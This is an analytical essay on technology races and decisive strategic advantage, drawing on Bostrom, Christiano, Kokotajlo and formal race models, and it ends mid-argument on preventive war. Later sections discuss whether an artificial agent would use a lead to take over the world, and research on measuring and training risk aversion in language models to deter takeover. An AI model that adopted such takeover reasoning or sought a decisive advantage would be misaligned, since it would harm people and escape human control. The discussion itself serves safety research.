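# Technology races and decisive strategic advantage beyond Bostrom's examples

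## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and the races Bostrom listed

A technology race is a contest between states, companies or research groups to be first with an invention that each wants or fears the others having. Usually the winner stays ahead for some months or years before the rest catch up. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked whether a winner might instead get so far ahead that it could take control of the world and keep it. The book is about machines that surpass human intelligence, but Bostrom looked at older races for nuclear weapons, missiles and space flight to judge how far ahead a front runner tends to be. The list is short, and many other historical races could test the idea.

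### The terms

Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". No state has clearly had one. The closest real case in the book is the United States from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom says only that it "may have had" a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. For a clear example, he imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged.

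Being much stronger than everyone else is not enough to give a country a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had enormous superiority in money and weapons but did not get the political result it wanted. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American forces quickly drove the government from power but could not control what came after.

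A local decisive advantage settles the outcome in only one region, war or market. The Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century is a common example, though people still argue over how much of it was due to technology and how much to disease and local allies.

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might use it to build a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that this agency can stop any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everybody followed and enforced, as long as it could solve the big global coordination problems, including arms races. A government of the whole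 Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Bostrom asks separately whether a front runner would get the advantage and whether it would then use it to form a singleton. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* combines the two questions, counting an advantage as decisive only if the actor has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own. On that definition, a bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity might be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. The definition is useful for judging threats but less suited to history, because a state that could have dominated the world and chose not to would never have had the advantage, and we could no longer ask why it didn't use it.

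It is also easy to confuse two measures of being ahead. Lead time is the time between the leader reaching a milestone and the next actor reaching it; for the atomic bomb it was 49 months. The capability gap is how much more the leader can do than its nearest rival at a given moment. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the lead time had run out, but the United States had well over a hundred bombs, so the capability gap was still very large. How large a gap a given lead time produces depends on how fast the technology is advancing. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that if progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a lead of 30 to 300 years then.

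An actor's expected advantage is the sum of the power it would hold in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. Bostrom remarks that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion. If the state loses everything when the gamble fails, its expected territory is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, the same as it started with. Bostrom gives this reluctance to gamble as one of several reasons human leaders might not use a decisive advantage.

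### Six races and two superpowers

The table of races in the book's fifth chapter covers six technologies and ten states: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa. An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, which Bostrom defines as a deployed system with a range of more than 5,000 km. A MIRV is a set of warheads carried by one missile and able to hit different targets. The first three states to reach each milestone, with Bostrom's estimate of the gap between the leader and the runner-up, are as follows.

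| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | United Kingdom, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | United Kingdom, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human launch | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
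| ICBM | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | United Kingdom, 1968 |
| MIRV | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | United Kingdom, 1979 |

The fusion bomb row gives the dates 1952 and 1953 but a gap of 36 months. Bostrom explains in his notes that the 1953 device was the first Soviet test to involve fusion reactions, but the first Soviet test of a "true" fusion bomb, with most of its power coming from fusion, was in 1955. The 36 months run to that later test. Counted to the 1953 test, the American lead was about nine months. Bostrom concedes that the gaps are somewhat arbitrary because they depend on what one accepts as an equivalent capability.

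Other rows are just as sensitive to which events are compared. The one-month gap in human launch holds only if Alan Shepard's suborbital flight in May 1961 counts as equivalent to Yuri Gagarin's orbit in April. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. For ICBMs, the choice even changes which country came first. The United States was first to deploy one, but the Soviet Union made the first successful flight, in August 1957.

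Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically significant projects. Of his six gaps, three are four months or less and three are three years or more. The six races are hard to treat as independent cases, because the same two states took the first two places in all of them. The three short gaps also all come from rocket races. Both states' early space launchers were largely adapted military missiles, so these three races are to some extent one race counted three times.

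The gap between the leader and the runner-up is also a poor guide to how fast a technology spreads afterward. A second state put a person in space within a month of the first, but a third took 42 years. The British ICBM entry, on the other hand, is for Polaris missiles that Britain bought from the United States.

Bostrom collected these numbers to compare them with the speed of a "takeoff", his word for the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and rival projects are usually months or years apart, the first project will probably finish its takeoff before the next one begins. If a takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. For lengths in between, either outcome is possible. Dates of first success are more or less the right data for this comparison, and the rough size of the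 lags matters more than their exact length.

Dates of first success are much less useful for judging dominance. They show who succeeded and in what order, but not how many weapons each side then built, whether the invention was useful, or how large the capability gap was during the lead. Sending people into orbit brought prestige but very little military power. The longest lead in the table, 60 months with MIRVs, gave the United States no power to dictate to the Soviet Union, which could still retaliate with single-warhead missiles. The atomic bomb had a shorter lead but came far closer to being decisive.

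The choice of races also limits what the table can show. Bostrom picked technologies that the superpowers regarded as important for military or symbolic reasons, so in every case a rich rival was trying hard to catch up. All the contestants are states, and all six races began before the public internet. Laggards often had help from espionage, published information and the knowledge that the technology was possible, but a Soviet spy in the 1940s had to carry secrets out on paper or in memory. We can therefore learn little from these races about companies, or about inventions that can be copied onto a memory stick. Bostrom mentions a few cases outside the table, including public-key cryptography and radar, though he says that exact gaps in months are hard to find for radar.

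### The diffusion objection

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to other actors through imitation, trade, espionage or independent discovery. It has sped up over the long run. According to Bostrom, China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after the Chinese. He thinks globalisation and surveillance might shorten these lags further but probably won't eliminate them, because some projects will happen to have better staff or luck.

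Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought diffusion was a much bigger obstacle than this. He made this objection in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in her weekly online reading group on the book. He argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition. A small group with a better technology will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. The group also has a reason to sell or lease its technology, which is worth more the more widely people use it. War weakens that motive, since a sale may strengthen the enemy, but it also pushes states into coalitions that share technology, until at most a handful of factions remain. Anyone who expects AI to give one project a decisive advantage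 therefore has to explain why AI would be an unusual technology.

Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

The 10,000-fold figure is rough. Ten thousand times a billion dollars is $10 trillion, and world output in 2014 was nearer $80 trillion. A reader objected that a project would need only enough to overcome the world's armies, not half its economy, or might steal what it could not produce. Christiano agreed that a 10,000-fold gain would still leave the team with a modest share of world output, and added that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He was less persuaded by the point about theft, because he thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to lose its assets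 to someone else's force than to seize the world's. The required gain also depends on where the team starts. By the same reckoning, a project with $100 billion would need a 100-fold gain. The structure of the argument survives these qualifications, since a small leader still has to be better by about the same factor as the rest of the world is bigger, and has to get there before others copy it.

Bostrom's answer in the book is that a leader advancing fast enough could get far ahead before its technology spreads. Imitation helps followers catch up, but this effect need not grow stronger as the lead widens. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist who drops so far back that the riders in front no longer shelter him from the wind. A follower that far behind may not understand what the leader is doing, or may lack the equipment to use the leader's technology, and a leader far enough ahead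 might stop information leaks or sabotage its rivals.

He then supposes that a project needs one year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches a crossover point, where the system starts contributing more to its own improvement than people do, and progress in the last three months is explosive. If the leader starts six months before the follower, it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while the follower won't reach even the crossover until month 15. The two takeoffs overlap and the lead stays at six months, but the gap in capability becomes enormous. Bostrom thinks the leader could use those months to disable its competitors for good.

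The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the follower copies nothing for half a year. Bostrom argues that a rival may need many months to switch to a better approach even when it can watch the leader closely. Larks, a reader in Grace's group, did not see why, since someone with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Bostrom observes in a note that an AI might be especially easy to steal because it is software. Kokotajlo, however, argues that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so they would not speed up a hundredfold just because research did. Even so, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats diffusion as the most convincing reason why a country that led in AI might fail to leave the others behind economically. It tentatively concludes that the leader could do so only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from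 spreading.

Christiano's view is closer to Bostrom's than it first appears. Christiano accepted that there were reasons to expect a decisive advantage from a very rapid leap in capability, especially one that few people saw coming, but he doubted that such a leap was likely. The six races cannot settle how likely it is, because none of them was for a technology that sped up its own development.

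### Grace's questions

Grace also cautioned that an AI system could be more capable than the rest of humanity combined and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if its many copies worked for different owners. She thought this was the usual outcome for new technologies. She expected that either selling the technology or hoarding it in the hope of taking over would be clearly better for a successful project in the circumstances, but she didn't know which. She suggested that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have withheld it to try to seize power alone.

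She then proposed three lines of research. One was to find out who has gained a decisive strategic advantage at a scale smaller than the world, and to use those cases to learn what characteristics a project would need to have one over the whole world. There are far more historical examples of these local decisive advantages than of global ones.

Another question was how well secrecy scales as a project grows. The cases Grace suggested include the Manhattan Project, the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, Bitcoin, the Stuxnet computer worm and Lockheed's Skunk Works, which designed secret aircraft. The Manhattan Project, the largest of these, suggests that a big project is hard to hide from a determined rival. The historian Wellerstein (2013) points out in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* that keeping the bomb from the Soviet Union was one of the project's aims, yet the Soviet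 Union learned almost everything about it.

The remaining question was how large the gaps in development time are between modern software projects, and what determines them. Grace wondered whether ideas spread because engineers talk to each other or change employers, and whether anyone ever gets so far ahead that others find it hard to follow. Bostrom thought large software projects might be a closer analogy to AI than bombs and rockets, but he left them out of his table. Companies release software in instalments, and rival products rarely do exactly the same thing, so there is often no single date on which the second project matched the first.

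## Models of how a lead grows, shrinks or is held back

Bostrom's table records how long each lead lasted but not why. The length of a lead depends partly on how hard each side works once it knows it is ahead or behind, and partly on how much the follower can copy. Simple models of these two factors aren't a reliable way to estimate the length of a real lead, but they show which assumptions make a lead grow and which make it disappear.

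### Who works harder, the leader or the laggard

Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) studies how states compete to be first with a new weapon. One of its examples is the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme of the 1980s to build a shield against ballistic missiles. A working shield might have made the Soviet nuclear arsenal much less valuable and left the United States in a dominant position.

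Koubi adapted a model of companies racing for a patent, and her results are easiest to understand next to the commercial version. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models two firms competing for a single prize. Each has to complete two equally hard stages, roughly research and then development. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed, meaning its chance per unit of time of finishing the current stage. Each extra bit of speed costs more than the last. Each firm can see the other's progress, and the first to finish both stages takes the whole prize.

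A firm speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals what it would gain by finishing its current stage. The leader would gain the prize minus the value of the position it already holds. The follower would gain only a tie, which is worth less than half the prize, so it spends less than the leader. If the follower catches up, both firms spend more, the old leader because it can no longer count on winning and the follower because it is now one stage from the prize.

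For example, let the prize be worth 3 and let the cost of working at a given speed be the square of that speed, with no fixed costs and no discounting of the future. Solving the model gives these rates of spending:

| Position in the race | Spending per unit of time |
|---|---|
| Neither firm has finished the first stage | 0.29 each |
| One stage ahead | 0.32 |
| One stage behind | 0.14 |
| Both firms are in the second stage | 1.00 each |

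With fixed costs, the follower may give up. Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations over a wide range of values and found that the firm that pulled ahead usually sped up while its rival slowed down. They never saw a firm spend more in response to falling behind, though they showed that this was possible in theory. So in a commercial race a lead tends to be self-reinforcing, and the follower needs luck to catch up.

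A state that finishes second in a race to develop a weapon still gets the weapon and can use it to deter the winner, whereas a company that finishes second in a patent race may be unable to sell its product. A state that stops its research still faces a better-armed rival. In Koubi's 1999 model, the laggard outspends the leader, which tends to close the gap.

A small change to the numerical example (not Koubi's own calculation) shows how this can happen. Suppose the race continues until both states have the weapon. While only one has it, that state enjoys a steady gain and the other suffers a steady loss. If the gain and the loss are equal, a state one stage ahead spends the same as a state one stage behind. If the loss is twice the gain, the laggard spends about 38% more than the leader. Once one side has finished, it can stop spending on that weapon while the other carries on.

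The result is fragile, though. A year earlier, Koubi (1998) had found the opposite in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*. In that model, the leader outspends the laggard, and both spend more when the laggard catches up, as in the patent race.

A firm or state that discounts the future also has more reason to hurry when the reward is near. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, two rivals tied in the second stage always spend more than two rivals tied in the first. This fits the conclusion of Koubi's 1998 article that states can agree by treaty to restrict research only in the early stages, before anyone has made a major breakthrough.

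Whether a lead grows depends a good deal on what the second finisher gets. If the first state to finish could disarm the other, second place would be worth nothing, and a race for a decisive strategic advantage would look more like a patent race than an ordinary arms race. The follower might then give up, as it sometimes does in Grossman and Shapiro's model. But a state that expects to be dominated, unlike a firm, could start a preventive war before the leader finishes.

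### Fielding less than the best

In the patent race, each firm knows how far the other has got but cannot copy its work without a licence. *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore, 2011) looks at a leader that can hide part of its progress from a rival that copies whatever it can see.

Each state has a hidden capacity x, the best technology it could put into service, and chooses a level s to field, which cannot be higher than x. In the next period, it can either improve on its own capacity and reach αx, where α is greater than 1, or imitate its rival and reach α times the level the rival fielded. It takes whichever is higher. The rival can copy only what the leader fields, so the leader's choice of s helps determine the rival's capacity in the next period.

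Let α be 1.1, the leader's capacity 200 and the rival's capacity 100. The rival can reach 110 by its own efforts. What else it can reach depends on the leader:

| Leader fields | Leader's capacity next period | Rival's capacity next period |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 220 | 220 |
| 110 | 220 | 121 |
| 100 | 220 | 110 |

A leader that fields everything is twice as strong as its rival today but has no lead tomorrow. A leader that fields 110 is only 10% stronger today but about 82% stronger tomorrow. If the rival fields all it has, the leader's strength ratios today and tomorrow multiply to the original ratio of 2, for any level the leader fields between 100 and 200. The leader uses up its lead by showing it. A leader that always fields 10% more than its rival has almost no hidden reserve left after seven periods.

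Withholding capacity lowers the leader's chance of winning if war comes early, because a state fights with what it has fielded. A simplified version with two periods shows the trade-off. Each side's chance of winning a war is its share of the total capacity fielded by both. Victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, and peace is worth the same to the leader whatever it fields. The rival always fields its full capacity, and the leader does so in the second period, when it has no later lead to protect.

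If the leader fields 200 at once, it has a 67% chance of winning a war today and a 50% chance of winning one in the next period. If it fields 110, the chances are 52% and 65%. Withholding costs about 14 percentage points today and gains between 14 and 15 tomorrow. The leader also has a discount factor δ, which is the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. If q₁ is the probability of war today and q₂ the probability that war first breaks out in the next period, fielding 110 is better when

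δ × q₂ × 0.145 > q₁ × 0.143.

If war is equally likely in both periods, withholding is better only when δ is above 0.98, so even a slightly impatient leader would field everything. If war is twice as likely in the next period, any δ above about 0.49 is enough. Withholding therefore maximises expected advantage when the present is fairly safe, war is more likely later and the leader cares about the future, while a leader that expects an attack this year should field the best it has.

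*America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'*, a 2017 article by Blanken, Stephen Rodriguez and Lepore, similarly advises a leader to push technology hard when competition is intense and to discourage or withhold it when competition is slack. Its main precedent is the nineteenth-century British navy, which discouraged submarines for decades. The article acknowledges that this example is harder to follow now, because the Victorian navy could largely control what the royal shipyards built, while start-ups and other private firms do much of the leading work in artificial intelligence and biotechnology.

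The model leaves out disadvantages that withholding technology often has. It assumes that hidden technology improves as fast as technology in service, as if engineers learned nothing from using it. It also lets the leader go from fielding 110 to fielding 220 in a single period, although a real state would need years to build a fleet and train its crews. Finally, it assumes that the rival sees only what the leader fields. If a spy could report the full 200, the leader would have no reason to hold anything back.

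AI companies also have internal systems that they have not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of competition between AI firms, assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others and start to earn profits only once they are deployed, after a delay. A company that holds back its best system thus gives up revenue as well as present strength, so Christiano's point that innovators usually have good reason to sell applies here too. An outsider who compares released products may also badly misjudge the capability gap. In the example above, the leader that fields 110 against 100 looks only slightly ahead, though it could field twice as much as its rival.

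### Leads when progress speeds up

Blanken and Lepore keep the pace of technology fixed at α, whereas Kokotajlo asked what happens to a lead when the pace increases. He argued in 2019 that a three-year lead could then be worth 30 years or more. His argument also needs the premise that a 30-year lead in the industrial era would have been decisive. He defended this mostly with examples of weapons, such as the iron-hulled steamships that made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years one state could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He was fairly confident of this but made clear that he was not a historian.

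No state got 30 years ahead. Kokotajlo thought this was because technology leaks out of whole economies. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past customs officials. He expected an AI project's technology to be much easier to keep secret, and to need secrecy for only a few years. He also thought that investors, a parent company or a government could fund the project for about five years without sales. DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, had never made a profit when he wrote.

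To show how the leader could stay ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined, he described projects that each make discoveries and either publish them or keep them secret. Every project can use all the public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with, even though the others together discover more. If having more discoveries to work with also speeds up research, that project's lead in discoveries widens.

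Kokotajlo put the chance that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more. In one illustration, he mistakenly equated a six-month lead midway through the process with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the speed, it would be 5 to 50 years.

He later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had mixed up a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose every project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 more ideas than the follower, which is a three-year lead. If progress then becomes ten times faster, every project gains 1,000 ideas a year, almost all of them public. The leader still has its extra 300 ideas, but the follower now needs only 0.3 years to gain that many. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 extra ideas.

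This undoes most of the original argument. At ten times the old speed, a 0.3-year lead represents as much progress as a three-year lead did before, so the acceleration hasn't helped the leader. Kokotajlo compared keeping a three-year lead through such a period to extending a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

The outcome changes if the leader makes most of the progress itself and keeps it secret. Suppose that after the speed-up the leader still gains 1,000 ideas a year, some public and some from secret research, and that the follower's secret research yields half as many ideas as the leader's. Starting from the same 300-idea lead, the position after three years would be:

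| Secret share of the leader's new ideas | Lead in ideas | Time the follower needs to gain that many |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 0.3 years |
| 10% | 450 | 0.5 years |
| 30% | 750 | 0.9 years |
| 90% | 1,650 | 3.0 years |

With these numbers, the leader has to produce about nine-tenths of its new ideas in secret to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage, but he gave no calculation. In the table, a 30% share gives a lead of 750 ideas, or seven and a half years of progress at the old rate, far short of 30 years. The table leaves out any tendency for ideas to speed up further research, which would help the leader.

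If every project keeps all its ideas secret and follows the same path, the lead in time stays fixed while the lead in ideas grows. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car is always three seconds behind. The capability gap can become enormous, as in Bostrom's takeoff example. If capability doubles every year, a one-year lead makes the leader twice as capable as the follower, and if it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 4,096 times as capable. Forethought applies this reasoning to whole economies, arguing that if growth keeps getting faster, a country that starts ahead pulls further ahead even when the others follow the same path.

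A commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. He agreed that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". The choice of measure makes little difference in a world where most progress is public, because the follower stays 300 ideas behind while the total available to both grows quickly. It matters much more when leaders hoard their ideas, because the two measures then diverge.

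*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following AI developer, distinguishes two measures of a lead, calendar lag and catch-up time. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. If the leader took six months to advance from the follower's current level to its own, and the follower, helped by copying, can do the same in two, the calendar lag is six months but the leader can pause for only two.

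Kokotajlo still thought that a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than in earlier periods of rapid change, because leaks would not keep pace with the technology. But he now saw a strong automatic tendency against it wherever many projects share in the progress. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a small group does not have to defeat a state in war if it can take control of the state from within, for instance by lobbying with the help of AI.

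The remaining question is whether a project could keep most of its progress secret. One reader of Forethought's analysis expected leaks to fall sharply once AI systems replaced human researchers, because no people would know the secrets and be able to sell them. On that view, even a head start of months might be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, argues that a rival may not need informants, because a well-resourced state that can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) can catch up immediately if it has the skill to run and improve the model. In Kokotajlo's model, the thief gets most of the leader's hoard at once, and the size of the lead before the theft hardly matters.

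## Why a leader may fail to maximise its expected advantage

A project that got far ahead and kept its secrets would still have to decide what to do with its lead. Bostrom thought that many things might stop a human organisation from using a decisive advantage but would not necessarily stop an artificial agent. But some political scientists who study why states fight instead of making deals argue that human leaders who expect a rival to catch up have a reason to attack while they still can.

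### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom's first explanation is that most people and organisations get less out of each extra unit of a resource than out of the one before. He writes that an "unbounded aggregative utility function", which adds up the value of every extra unit with no upper limit, does not represent their preferences well. His examples are a state that won't gamble all its territory and a person who won't bet all her capital on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it. Both gambles only break even on average, so refusing them loses no expected resources. The examples suggest that people and states dislike large risks, but not how much expected gain they would give up to avoid one.

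Some actors do not maximise expected utility. They may have what Bostrom calls fundamental risk aversion, a dislike of gambling that goes beyond diminishing returns. They may satisfice, settling for whatever is good enough. They may also accept moral side-constraints, which rule out certain acts however good the results would be. Bostrom adds that people often seem to be acting out an identity or a social role instead of pursuing a goal. For instance, an army officer who sees herself as the servant of an elected government may never weigh the benefits of a coup.

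Uncertainty strengthens these restraints. Even successful revolutions often fail to achieve what their leaders promised, and people hesitate before an act that is irreversible, breaks established norms and has no precedent.

A group also has to worry about its own members. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could do the same to the other fifteen. Nobody in the original hundred can be sure of ending up among the winners, so each has a reason to defend the existing rules.

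The last reason is cost. Bostrom mainly discusses the cost of taking power, which he calls "almost unthinkably large" for a nuclear war of world conquest, even when only one country had the bomb. A negotiated world authority over nuclear weapons might have cost much less. He says little here about the cost of keeping control afterwards, although that was the harder part for the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq.

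### A worked example

Suppose a leader that presses its lead has a 50% chance of ending up with 100 units of power and a 50% chance of ending up with none. If it holds back, it is certain to have 30 units. The expected advantage from pressing is 0.5 × 100 = 50 units. A leader that values power linearly, so that 100 units are worth twice as much to it as 50, will press.

Now suppose the actor's utility is the square root of its power. To this actor, 100 units are worth 10 and 30 units are worth about 5.48. Pressing is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the actor holds back. It would swap the gamble for any certain amount above 25 units, since the square root of 25 is 5. By holding back, it gives up 20 units of expected power but maximises its expected utility.

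The effort of keeping control can make the linear actor hold back too. If ruling what it has won uses up c units, and only after a victory, pressing is worth 0.5 × (100 − c). This is less than the 30 units from holding back when c is above 40. If the actor loses the c units whether or not it wins, as it would by fighting, it holds back when c is above 20.

| Actor and situation | Value of pressing | Value of holding back | Choice |
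|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no cost of control | 50 | 30 | Press |
| Square root, no cost of control | 5 | 5.48 | Hold back |
| Linear, control costs 40 after a victory | 30 | 30 | Either |
| Linear, control costs 50 after a victory | 25 | 30 | Hold back |
| Square root, no cost of control, 60% chance of success | 6 | 5.48 | Press |

The actor with linear utility that holds back because of the cost is still maximising its expected advantage net of that cost, so only the actor with square-root utility gives up expected power.

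The last row shows that risk aversion can explain only some cases of restraint. The square-root actor presses once its chance of success is above about 55%, and if success were certain, anyone who preferred more power to less would press. But a high chance of success is a large part of what makes an advantage decisive. Risk aversion is therefore a good explanation for restraint only when the outcome was in doubt. A leader that held back when it was sure to win with little loss must have had enough power already, objected to the act itself, or failed to see its opportunity.

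### Whether an artificial agent would hold back

Bostrom argues only that an artificial agent need not have diminishing returns from resources, dislike risk, accept moral constraints or act out a social role. It might also foresee the results of a takeover more clearly than people could. If it were a single unified agent, it would have no internal factions to fear, and a large enough technological lead would let it take over with little effort or loss. In a note, he concedes that if a group of humans controls the AI, the problem of internal betrayal may return, unless they have found new ways to bind themselves to an agreement.

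Researchers can now test part of this claim. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a fixed number of tokens in a game and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.1 treated it as worth about 9.3. GPT-5.6 reached 9.5, the score of a perfectly risk-neutral player on this test. The researchers think newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 more cautious still, so models do not seem to inevitably become risk-neutral as they become more capable.

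When the prizes were in dollars, all four frontier models in this experiment also became more cautious as the gamble's expected value rose from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral at $10 but valued the $10 million gamble at about 8% less than its expected value. For Claude Sonnet 5, the discount grew from 10% to 24%. In some realistic scenarios, where a bad result would close a bridge or lead the authorities to seize a bank, some models seemed to treat the danger threshold as one they must never cross, which is close to a side-constraint.

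Hypothetical bets of $10 million are very different from a bid for world power, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict what it does when it acts on its own. Still, current models already differ in their attitudes to risk, and much of Bostrom's argument depends on those attitudes.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers should train this trait into AI systems on purpose. Suppose an AI with the wrong goals has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Now give it the utility function

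u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars. This function can never rise above 1, and it gets close to 1 within a few hundred dollars. Even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Forethought suggests that risk aversion is a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. But its plan fails with an AI that is almost certain to succeed, as the example with 100 units would lead one to expect.

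Developers seem able to instil some of this caution by giving a model an identity to act out. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models to behave as if their prompt always contained a written description of their character, which included the line "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". Two Gemma models from Google became about as risk-averse as copies that had the description in their prompt, while two Qwen models from Alibaba improved much less. Statements about identity worked better than descriptions of a procedure on all four models. As side effects, all four became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a good bet.

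### Three explanations of an unused lead

If a leader has not used its lead, the lead may never have been decisive. The leader may also have cared about something other than expected power, such as safety or moral principle, or it may have misjudged its position or been too divided to act.

Readers in Grace's online group disagreed about whether the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. JoshuaFox thought it could have, if it had used its bombs without moral restraint. Lumifer doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Larks suggested that the United States would probably have refused even a 50% chance of world hegemony if it also meant a 50% chance of destruction. Grace remarked that even if the country could have dominated the world, any small group inside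 it would have struggled to do so.

The fact that a leader held back is compatible with all these views, so historians also need evidence about what the leader could do and what it believed. Mikaelson and colleagues describe a similar problem with individual choices. Someone who prefers a small certain sum to a small chance of a fortune may dislike risk, or may have no use for a fortune.

Historians can judge whether a lead was decisive by counting usable weapons and the means of delivering them, and by asking how well the rival could have recovered or hit back. Secret assessments from the time are especially useful. If the leader's own planners expected to lose, or to win only with ruinous losses, the lead was probably not decisive, though the planners may have been wrong.

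If leaders expected to win with acceptable losses and still refused to press their advantage, that would be evidence of a motive other than power. Their response to improving odds also matters, because a risk-averse leader should become more willing to act as success becomes more certain, whereas one with a moral objection should keep refusing. Public speeches are weak evidence, because a leader that cannot win has good reason to present its restraint as a principle.

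Evidence of misjudgement would be a difference between what the leaders believed and what the archives later revealed. For example, they may have overestimated the rival's forces or expected their own lead to last longer than it did. Evidence of division within the government would include a plan that one ministry supported and another blocked.

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same case. Or the leader may have been maximising its power all along, and held back to give its rival less to copy, as in Blanken and Lepore's model.

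### Why a fading lead can cause a war

In the worked example, a leader that holds back is certain to keep 30 units, but a leader that expects its rival to catch up cannot count on that. If holding back were worth fewer than 25 units, even the square-root actor would press.

War is costly, so there should always be a peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars still happen. He explains preventive war as a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one of them will later have a reason to break it.

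In his model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 unit in each period, say a year. Each year, the rising rival demands a share and the declining leader either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit from then on. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only 50% from next year onward, and a war costs it 2 units. Each year's benefit counts for 90% as much as the previous year's, so an income of 1 unit a year forever is worth 10 units today.

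If the leader attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 units. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 units, so the rival will then offer no more than 0.3 units a year, just enough to prevent war. That future income is worth 2.7 units today. The rival can also hand over at most all of this year's benefit, which is worth 1 unit. Peace is therefore worth at most 3.7 units to the leader, less than the 6 it expects from attacking, so it attacks.

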